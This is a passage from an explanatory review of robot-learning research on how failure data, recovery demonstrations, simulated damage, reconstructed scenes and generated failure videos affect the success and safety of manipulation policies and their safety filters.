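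| Training | Success, standard scenes | Success, randomised scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 80.1% | 80.2% |
| World model trained only on successes | 82.4% | 81.9% |
| World model also trained on failures | 83.0% | 83.5% |
| Failures matched with similar successes | 85.7% | 86.1% |

Adding failures to the training data raised the success rate by only 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points. Matching them with similar successes added another 2.6 to 2.7 points, so how the researchers used the failures seems to have mattered more than simply including them.

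The evidence from a physical robot is much weaker. The researchers recorded 300 expert demonstrations and 60 failures on three pick-and-place tasks with tight tolerances. *WorldGuide* succeeded in 11 of 60 test runs, and two established policies, π0 and π0.5, succeeded in 7 each. A difference of four runs could easily be due to chance. After an initial mistake, all three policies often repeated the same unsuccessful movement.

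### Recording the way back

A policy trained only on clean demonstrations has no examples of recovering from a mistake. Recoveries are also rare in ordinary data. Hu and colleagues found a recovery in only 3.68% of runs in a 1% sample of DROID. Ye and colleagues list the collection of failure and recovery data as one of six open challenges for robot learning.

In RaC, an operator takes over when the policy seems about to fail, moves the robot back to a familiar position, and then completes the current step of the task. The run then ends, even if later steps remain. A heat map on the camera view shows the operator where to return by marking where the grippers spent most of their time in the original demonstrations.

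The policy trains by ordinary imitation on the original demonstrations, the operator's segments and any complete runs that succeeded without help. It therefore learns to output the operator's movements, including the retreat. The retreat can be easier to learn than the task itself, because the robot can try again from many positions, while only a narrow range of movements will get a hanger into a shirt collar.

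The operator's decision to take over acts as the label. Operators who step in too early may teach the policy to retreat from harmless situations. If they step in too late, for example when a cup is already falling, there may be no recovery left to demonstrate. The policy also copies clumsy or forceful recoveries, because nothing marks them as bad.

Hu and colleagues tested RaC on a two-armed robot that hung up shirts, sealed airtight containers and packed takeaway boxes. Trained on about five hours of data, the robot completed the whole shirt task in 78.3% of 60 runs. They compare this with an earlier system, ALOHA Unleashed, which reached 75% with about 89 hours of demonstrations. The robots and test conditions differed, and the 95% confidence interval for RaC runs from 66% to 87%. The comparison suggests that RaC needs much less data, but not that it succeeds more often.

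Tests on the same robot are better evidence. On the shirt task, RaC was at least twice as data-efficient as collecting more full demonstrations. It also outperformed a method in which operators corrected the robot without first having to move it back. In a simulated assembly task, ending the run after each correction worked better than letting it continue.

Policies from later rounds of training made more recoveries in their successful runs and succeeded more often. Hu and colleagues compare this to language models that do better when they spend longer reasoning. But the later policies had also trained on more data, so the correlation alone doesn't show how much the retries helped.

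### When more success means more damage

Retrying can raise both the success rate and the amount of damage. Suppose each attempt to grasp the cup has a 60% chance of success, a 5% chance of cracking it and a 35% chance of missing harmlessly. If the robot can retry after a miss, up to three attempts in total, the chance of success rises from 60% to 88% and the chance of cracking the cup rises from 5% to 7.4%. The robot still cracks one cup for every 12 successes, so whether it has become less safe depends on whether damage is counted per run or per completed task.

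The main results are success rates and completion times for HIL-SERL, success rates and successful runs per hour for π∗0.6, and success rates and task progress for RaC. None of these is a separate count of harm. In one simulated run that Hu and colleagues counted as successful, a policy trained on full demonstrations kept pressing with excessive force during an insertion.

Some success criteria do include harm. An espresso run by π∗0.6 counted as a failure if the robot spilled the coffee or dropped the portafilter, the metal holder for the ground coffee. Running out of time also counted as a failure, so halving the failure rate doesn't necessarily halve the number of spills. Luo and colleagues report that a computer still started after HIL-SERL had assembled parts of it, and that training did not damage the delicate components. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show how close the robot came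 to damaging them.

Training for speed could also make impacts harder, because the peak force rises with the arm's speed. A robot that completes more runs per hour may hesitate less, or it may touch objects at higher speed. A force sensor at the wrist could distinguish the two.

### Continuing after a filter changes the action

One way to improve both success and safety is to let a filter prevent harm and train the policy to finish the task after the filter intervenes. But the filter moves the robot into situations missing from the demonstrations. If every demonstration goes straight from a sponge to a basket, the policy may fail to finish the task after the filter steers the robot around a bottle.

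*Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with InteR-VLA, which trains the policy by plain imitation on safe, successful demonstrations that follow different paths. In one version, operators take curved routes or pass to the left or right even though nothing blocks the direct path. In the other, they steer above or around obstacles that block it. Neither version includes collisions for the policy to copy.

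The argument for varying the paths uses the total difference between two distributions of states, which is 0 if they are identical and 2 if they don't overlap. Suppose the states in ordinary demonstrations differ by 1.6 from those the robot reaches under the filter, and the states in varied demonstrations differ by 0.8. If 75% of the dataset is varied, the whole dataset differs from the filtered states by at most $0.25 \times 1.6 + 0.75 \times 0.8 = 1.0$. This reduction depends on the varied demonstrations being closer to the filtered states, which researchers can't check until the robot runs with the filter, and closer coverage still doesn't guarantee success.

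Huang and colleagues tested two general-purpose models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, on a real robot arm. It had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle always blocking the direct path. Their filter measures the distance between an ellipsoid around the gripper and another around the obstacle, and makes the smallest change to the action that keeps the ellipsoids apart. Unlike the learned filters described earlier, it needs no recorded collisions.

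Each policy trained on 200 demonstrations, 50 of which were the same for every method. The table gives the share of 20 runs that completed the task without a collision:

| Demonstrations and filter | Sponge, π0.5 | Sponge, GR00T | Drawer, π0.5 | Drawer, GR00T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no filter | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary, with filter | 5% | 40% | 5% | 40% |
| Varied paths, with filter | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
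| Paths around obstacles, with filter | 75% | 75% | 90% | 90% |

Without the filter (first row), the policies completed the task in 30 to 70% of runs but hit the obstacle every time, so the success rate alone is misleading. The filter prevented all collisions, but π0.5 then completed the task in only 5% of runs. Varying the demonstrations restored most of the lost success without loosening the filter.

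The variety of demonstrations seems to matter more than their number. With 50 extra demonstrations instead of 150, the two InteR-VLA versions still completed 50 to 60% of sponge runs safely, compared with 5% after training on ordinary demonstrations. Some of the benefit also carried over between tasks. π0.5 closed the drawer safely in 65% of runs after training on 100 ordinary drawer demonstrations and 100 sponge demonstrations with paths around obstacles, compared with 5% after training on only ordinary demonstrations.

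But the demonstrations could not replace the filter. When Huang and colleagues switched it off for π0.5 on the sponge task, 80% of runs avoided collisions after training on varied paths, and 65% did after training on paths around obstacles. With unfamiliar obstacles, these figures fell to 50% and 35%. None of the demonstrations contained a collision, so the experiment doesn't show whether labelled failures would have made the unfiltered policy safer. Testing that would require training two copies of the policy on the same demonstrations, adding labelled collisions to one copy's training data, and counting how often each copy hits the obstacle without a filter.

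## How much unsafe real-robot data is needed, and can anything replace it?

Researchers have to decide which collisions or spills to record and label for the training data. A hundred and fifty identical spills show that one lift empties the bag, but very little about other lifts. If spilling depends on the lifting speed, the position of the grip and how full the bag is, trying every combination of five values for each takes 125 lifts. Adding five tilt angles raises the total to 625.

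A collector can skip some of these combinations, because a lift that spills at one speed will almost certainly spill at a higher one. If the collector tests the middle of five speeds first and then halves the remaining range each time, they can find where spilling starts in at most three lifts. For five grips and five fill levels, this takes at most 75 lifts instead of 125, if repeating a lift gives the same result. The number of failures needed depends on how many conditions affect the outcome and how well the recordings cover them.

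### The car that never turned right

The recordings also have to cover the actions that prevent a violation. Nakamura and colleagues tested this with a simulated car that could go straight, turn left or turn right near a round obstacle. They trained one latent safety filter on 2,000 runs of random driving with all three actions, and another on data without right turns. The second filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the collision. They show this on a map of the unsafe set but don't give an error rate.

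For example, suppose the car, whose tightest turn has a radius of 80 cm, is one metre short of the obstacle's centre, on a path that would pass 30 cm to the right of that centre. Going straight or turning left would cause a collision, but turning right would clear the obstacle by about 19 cm. A filter that has learned nothing about right turns treats a collision as unavoidable and gives the state a negative value. If the filter then takes control, nothing it has learned favours turning right.

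More recorded crashes wouldn't correct this mistake, because the filter needs examples of right turns. Similarly, if a robot arm's gripper never tightens in any recording of a slipping cup, a filter may learn to predict that every slip ends in a drop. This is a good reason to include random movements in the data, as the Skittles study did.

### False confidence in unfamiliar situations

Missing data can also make a filter overconfident. A world model predicts an outcome for any input, including a bag unlike those in its training data, and may wrongly predict that the sweets will stay inside. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian warn in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) that a robot relying on such predictions can take unsafe actions. They cite an uncertainty-aware latent safety filter that Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy designed in 2025 to avoid failures outside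 the training data.

A common way to estimate a model's uncertainty is to train several copies from different random starting points and compare their predictions. Suppose five copies predict how far the sweets will stay from the opening of a familiar bag, and all predict about 3 cm. For an unfamiliar bag, they predict 8, 5, 3, 1 and −2 cm, where the negative value means a spill. The average is again 3 cm, but the predictions vary widely. A filter can treat variation above a set limit as a danger and block the lift of the unfamiliar bag.

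This makes the robot more cautious where data are missing, but it doesn't locate the boundary of the unsafe set. The filter will also block harmless unfamiliar actions until someone records their outcomes.

Agreement between copies of a model also isn't enough to call an action safe, because the copies can all be wrong. *TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) used disagreement among five copies of a policy to identify unsafe steps. Disagreement was higher on an unsafe step than on a safe one only 52.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the policy failed in familiar situations, the copies tended to choose the same wrong action. This test compared policies rather than world models, so we can infer little from it about how well Seo and colleagues' filter works.

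### When safe and unsafe states look alike to the filter

Even data with good coverage won't help if the world model discards the information that separates safe states from unsafe ones. If a safe state and an unsafe one produce the same latent state, the filter has to treat them alike, and a filter set to miss few violations will reject both.

Mootz and colleagues measure how much unnecessary refusal this causes. They divide recorded state-action pairs into cells, each containing similar latent states and similar actions. Cell $j$ contains $a_j$ safe actions and $b_j$ unsafe ones. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one:

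$$D_0 = \frac{\sum_{j:\,b_j \ge 1} a_j}{\sum_j a_j}.$$

The overlap is the share of safe actions that fall in cells with at least one unsafe action. A filter that makes one decision per cell must provably refuse at least this share of the safe actions to catch every unsafe action in the data. For example, suppose three cells each contain 100 safe actions, and they contain 0, 1 and 40 unsafe actions respectively. The filter must refuse everything in the last two cells, which hold 200 of the 300 safe actions, so the overlap is two thirds. The single unsafe action in the second cell causes 100 unnecessary refusals, as many as the 40 in the third.

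If a researcher records an unsafe action that falls in the clean cell, the overlap rises to 100%. If the cells and safe recordings stay the same, adding unsafe examples cannot lower the overlap. Recording more failures can therefore make such a filter reject more safe actions, unless the model also learns to distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones.

The experiment used a simulated ball in a U-shaped maze with a randomly placed block. The block appeared in the camera images but not in the readings of the ball's position and speed. Mootz and colleagues compared three ways to use the safety labels, and set each filter's threshold so that it accepted about 2% of unsafe actions.

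| Use of the safety labels | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block collisions missed | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a classifier on an unchanged world model | 96–97% | 30.2% | 15.3% | 39% |
| Train the world model as well | 94–96% | 31.8% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Train a separate image encoder | 44–46% | 16.1% | 2.9% | 72% |

Without a filter, the ball also reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 48% of all runs ended in a collision. The separate encoder cut collisions to 7% of runs without reducing the share of goals reached.

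The missed block collisions show why an average error rate can mislead. All three filters missed about 2% of unsafe actions overall, but the one on the unchanged world model missed 15.3% of those that were unsafe because of the block. The researchers then built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so the same action was safe in one and unsafe in the other. This filter couldn't distinguish the two scenes in any pair. The camera had recorded the block, but the world model's training rewarded only predictions that depended little on it.

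These results come from one maze and one world model, with no physical robot. The percentages also depend on cell size. With twice as many cells, the overlap fell to 84–86% for the unchanged world model and 37% for the separate encoder. But the calculation needs only labelled recordings, so a laboratory could run it on its existing data before collecting more unsafe data.

### A filter that made the robot less successful

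A filter can also do worse than no filter. In *Online Safety Filter for Deformable Object Manipulation with Horizon Agnostic Neural Operators*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot that moves floating objects by moving the water around them. In one task, the robot sprays water to push a cube into a target area, and in the other, it paddles with a spatula to bring two objects together.

| Filter | Safe runs, pushing a cube | Safe runs, gathering objects |
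|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 45.5% |
| Trained offline and then fixed | 18.2% | 27.3% |
| Updated predictions at every step | 80.2% | 63.6% |

In this study, "safe" means that the objects reach the target area or the required distance and stay there, so the study measures something closer to task success than to avoiding harm. A cube that never reaches its target counts as unsafe even if no harm occurs.

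The neural network behind the online filter's predictions stays fixed during a run, so the filter doesn't learn from new failures. At every step, the filter adds the proposed action to those already carried out, predicts the resulting motion and uses the latest observation to correct the action. Li and colleagues conclude that a filter must adapt to the current policy and surroundings, but their experiment supports using up-to-date observations more than collecting extra data during a run.

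The filter also has a rule that would be risky on a physical robot. If its correction exceeds a set limit, it lets the original action through, because a large correction may mean that the model is wrong. With an open bag of sweets, the hardest pulls could need the largest corrections, so the filter could let them through. The test may also have been very small, since the percentages for gathering objects match 5, 3 and 7 out of 11 runs.

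### Damage in simulation

A simulator can produce any number of unsafe runs. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) describes a set of 5,000 simulated trajectories, 88.6% of which contain a violation. That is about 4,430 unsafe trajectories, roughly 30 times the number of deliberate spills in the Skittles study. But violations here include any contact that disturbs a specified object, so a light nudge and a smashed glass can get the same label.

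Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIEVERSE*, grade the damage instead. Their software adds a health score to each object and to the robot, starting at 100 and falling with damage from force, heat or liquid. For force, the damage in one time step is

$$d = \Lambda \max(\alpha F_\parallel + \beta F_\perp - E,\ 0).$$

$F_\parallel$ is the part of the contact force along the object's acceleration, which is large in an impact. $F_\perp$ is the rest, such as the squeeze on a cup held still. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each part matters, $E$ is the load the object can take without damage, and $\Lambda$ sets how fast damage builds up beyond that load. For example, if a cup has $\alpha = \beta = 1$, $E = 20$ newtons and $\Lambda = 0.5$ points per newton, an impact force of 12 newtons combined with a squeeze of 18 newtons exceeds the limit by 10 newtons, and the cup loses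 5 points. A run counts as safe only if every object stays above 95 points, so one such step makes the run unsafe.

Operators steering the simulated robot see the health scores as live bars, and damaged objects turn red. The bars also show damage outside the camera's view, such as when a bottle falls behind a shelf. The display warns operators during a run, whereas the feedback system for the humanoid could warn them only afterwards.

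Balaji and colleagues trained imitation policies on five tasks with different selections of demonstrations, and ran each policy 30 times per task. After training on all the demonstrations, the policy for wiping a countertop finished every run, but only 35% of the runs were safe. Policies were substantially safer when they trained only on demonstrations recorded with the health bars, or when the researchers removed damaging demonstrations. The researchers also tried removing only the steps that led to damage within the next eight steps, which keeps more of the data but can miss damage that takes longer to appear.

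These policies don't learn from damage, because the software either prevents it or deletes the record of it. In reinforcement learning, damage enters the reward as a penalty. This penalty raised the share of runs that were both successful and safe from 20% to 100% when moving a cup of water, and from 13% to 33% when shelving a cereal box.

For the physical test, the researchers moved policies trained entirely in simulation to a Franka arm. It had to put a cereal box on a shelf beside fragile objects, and pour water near a laptop. The policies received the positions of the objects instead of camera images. Each method had 10 runs per task:

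| Training demonstrations | Task completed | Completed safely | Unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded without health bars | 14 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| All, with damaging runs removed | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

A difference this large is very unlikely to be chance, and achieving it required no real spills during training. But the comparison can't separate the effect of the health bars from that of removing damaging runs, because the second set also included demonstrations recorded with the bars. The researchers also judged safety by visible outcomes, such as a toppled bottle or water on the laptop, so a grip that strained an object without visibly damaging it would have counted as safe.

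Simulated damage is only as accurate as the limits that people enter for each object. Balaji and colleagues set these limits by hand and describe their damage models as approximations. Approximate limits are enough to teach a robot to keep water away from a laptop, because any spill is bad. But to teach it how hard to hold a thin cup, someone has to break real cups to measure the force at which they crack.

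### Failures in a reconstructed scene

A simulator built from generic kitchens may not match the table where the robot works, so Ahmed and Begum reconstruct the actual scene from 100 photographs. They use Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small coloured blobs that software can draw from any viewpoint. The process takes about 20 minutes.

Ahmed and Begum then run the trained policy in the reconstruction about 500 times per task. They move objects by up to 5 cm, turn them by up to 30 degrees and add noise, which makes about 40% of the runs fail. This gives about 200 failures per task without using the real robot. The policy still needs real data, and they recorded 45 demonstrations per task by guiding the arm by hand.

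A small network scores each moment by whether the object is in view, whether the image resembles the demonstrations and whether the gripper is well placed to grasp it. Let $h(s,a)$ be this combined score. A second network learns

$$Q(s,a) = \min\{h(s,a),\ \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s'))\},$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\pi(s')$ is the action the policy would take there. This resembles the reachability formula, but without the maximum over actions. It therefore estimates the lowest score that the current policy will reach, rather than the best the arm could do. If the estimate for a proposed action is negative, the software changes the action in small steps in the direction that raises $Q$ fastest. It usually needs three to five steps.

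On the real arm, success at picking up a wrapped candy rose from a reported 25% to 100%, and success at moving one to a bowl rose from 20% to 100%, with 50 runs in each condition. The 25% can't be exact, because 25% of 50 runs is 12.5. Fifty successes in a row are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. The improvement is still large, and the researchers achieved it without collecting failures on the arm.

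The arm was tested only on changes like those in the reconstruction. The predictions became unreliable when Ahmed and Begum moved objects more than 5 cm or turned them more than 30 degrees. The study also defines safety as completing the task, so crushing the candy on the way to the bowl would lower the score only if the robot then failed to finish.

The reconstruction shows where objects are but doesn't calculate contact forces or friction. It predicted success for 8% of the grasps that failed in reality. Ahmed and Begum conclude that the learned safe set may be slightly too large near contact, where crushing and slipping happen.

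### Generated failure videos

Another approach reuses real failures in new settings. For *FailureGen*, researchers at NVIDIA recorded a two-armed robot picking up reels of electronic components, passing them between its hands and stacking them. Their training set had 66 real runs, including 29 failures (missed pickups, slips and drops).

The method takes the robot's motion from a failed run and the opening image from a successful one. A world model then generates a video of that motion in the new scene. For example, a motion that dropped a reel beside a bin in the original recording produces a drop onto the table in the new scene. The transferred motion doesn't always cause the intended failure, so the researchers label what the video shows, not what they intended.

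They paired each of 27 real failures with two scenes and generated two videos per pairing, 108 in total. They selected 75 that showed a failure, including six that showed a different failure from the one intended. Across all their experiments, they discarded about one video in ten because of visual errors or unclear outcomes.

The researchers then tested failure detectors on real recordings from a separate session:

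| Training data | Failures detected | Clean runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None for this task | 25 of 36 | 41 of 41 |
| Real runs, as many normal moments as failure moments | 21 of 36 | 4 of 41 |
| Real runs, five normal moments for each failure moment | 28 of 36 | 5 of 41 |
| Real runs and generated failures | 33 of 36 | 0 of 41 |

The detector in the first row found 25 failures only because it raised the alarm in every run. Among the others, a detector trained with generated videos found five more failures than the best one trained on real data alone. But the third detector found seven more than the second because the researchers changed how they used the real data, without adding any failures to it. They trained the third detector on more normal moments, gave failures more weight and trained it for longer. With only 36 failures in the test, chance could also explain part of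 the gain from the videos.

A second experiment used three tasks from ViFailback, the dataset of mostly staged failures. Generated videos raised one model's accuracy from 84.4% to 97.0% at judging whether a can had gone into a drawer. They helped much less on the task of putting a small tube into a rack, where the two models still missed about half of the failures. A tube slightly out of its slot looks much like one that is in place, and generating more video doesn't make the difference easier to see.

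Both experiments tested whether failures could be detected in recordings, not whether a robot could avoid them. The videos contain no force measurements. The method also needs a real failure to start from, so it can move a known drop to a new table but cannot produce an accident that nobody has recorded. Pacaud and colleagues' altered recordings have a similar limit because they add no new contacts.

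### Learning only from successes

Detectors trained only on successes need no failure data because they flag whatever looks unusual. For example, one of the scores in *TAIL-Safe* measures how far a new image's features are from their average across the demonstrations, relative to their spread. If a feature averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a reading of 16 is three standard deviations away and probably unfamiliar.

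This method flags whatever differs from the demonstrations, which may not be what is dangerous. If people always lifted the bag at 5 to 15 cm per second and the sweets spill only above 40, the detector may flag a harmless lift at 20. It may also miss a gripper that moves normally but squeezes too hard. Ahmed and Begum found that a score for the current moment can also be good shortly before a failure. In such cases, their estimate of the rest of the run separated safe moments from unsafe ones about three times as well as that score did.

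FIDeL, Rolland and colleagues' detector, had the same problem in the real-robot tests described earlier. It missed some failures and often flagged harmless images. Training on successes can give a robot a signal to stop and call a person, but it doesn't teach the robot which actions would cause harm.

### What each substitute leaves to the real robot

| Substitute | What it replaces | Real data it still needs | Hazards it can miss |
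|---|---|---|---|
| *OOPSIEVERSE* | Real damage during training | Measurements to set damage limits, and test runs | Damage that the simulator models wrongly, and strain too slight to see in the test |
| *TAIL-Safe* | Failed runs on the arm | 45 demonstrations per task and photographs of the scene | Excessive force, friction and objects moved beyond the tested range |
| *FailureGen* | Repeating known failures in new scenes | 66 runs, including 29 failures | New kinds of failure and harm that video doesn't show |
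| FIDeL | Failures in the detector's training data | Successful runs, and failures to test it | Danger that looks normal, and steps in the wrong order |

The simulated and reconstructed scenes can replace most real failures when the hazard depends on where objects are, such as a bottle at the edge of a shelf. All four substitutes are weakest when the hazard depends on force, friction or hidden contents. Real failures are worth collecting mainly for those hazards, and for checking how often a substitute is wrong.

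### How many real failures are enough?

None of the studies discussed here trained the same filter on different numbers of real unsafe examples and then measured safety on a physical robot. The closest result is from a simulated block task in Recovery RL, where the method still worked well with 1,000 recorded transitions but did clearly worse with fewer. Those 1,000 transitions included about 18 violations, if violations were as common in them as in the full dataset. *FailureGen* added generated failures but kept the number of real ones at 29.

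The Skittles filter got its result with 150 real spills, but we can't tell from that whether 50 would have done as well or whether 500 would have prevented the spills that remained. The same is true of the amounts other teams chose.

A direct test would be to train five filters on 0, 25, 50, 100 and 150 real spills, keeping the other recordings the same. Training another filter on 50 spills that all used the same grip and speed would show how much the variety of spills matters, apart from their number. Replacing some of the real spills with simulated or generated ones would show how many real spills each substitute can replace.

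Most of the work would be in the evaluation. With the Skittles filter, the robot still spilled in about 26% of runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change that halves this rate, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need roughly 140 runs with each filter, compared with 15 in the original test. Comparing five filters would take about 700 runs, about half as many as the researchers recorded to train the original filter.
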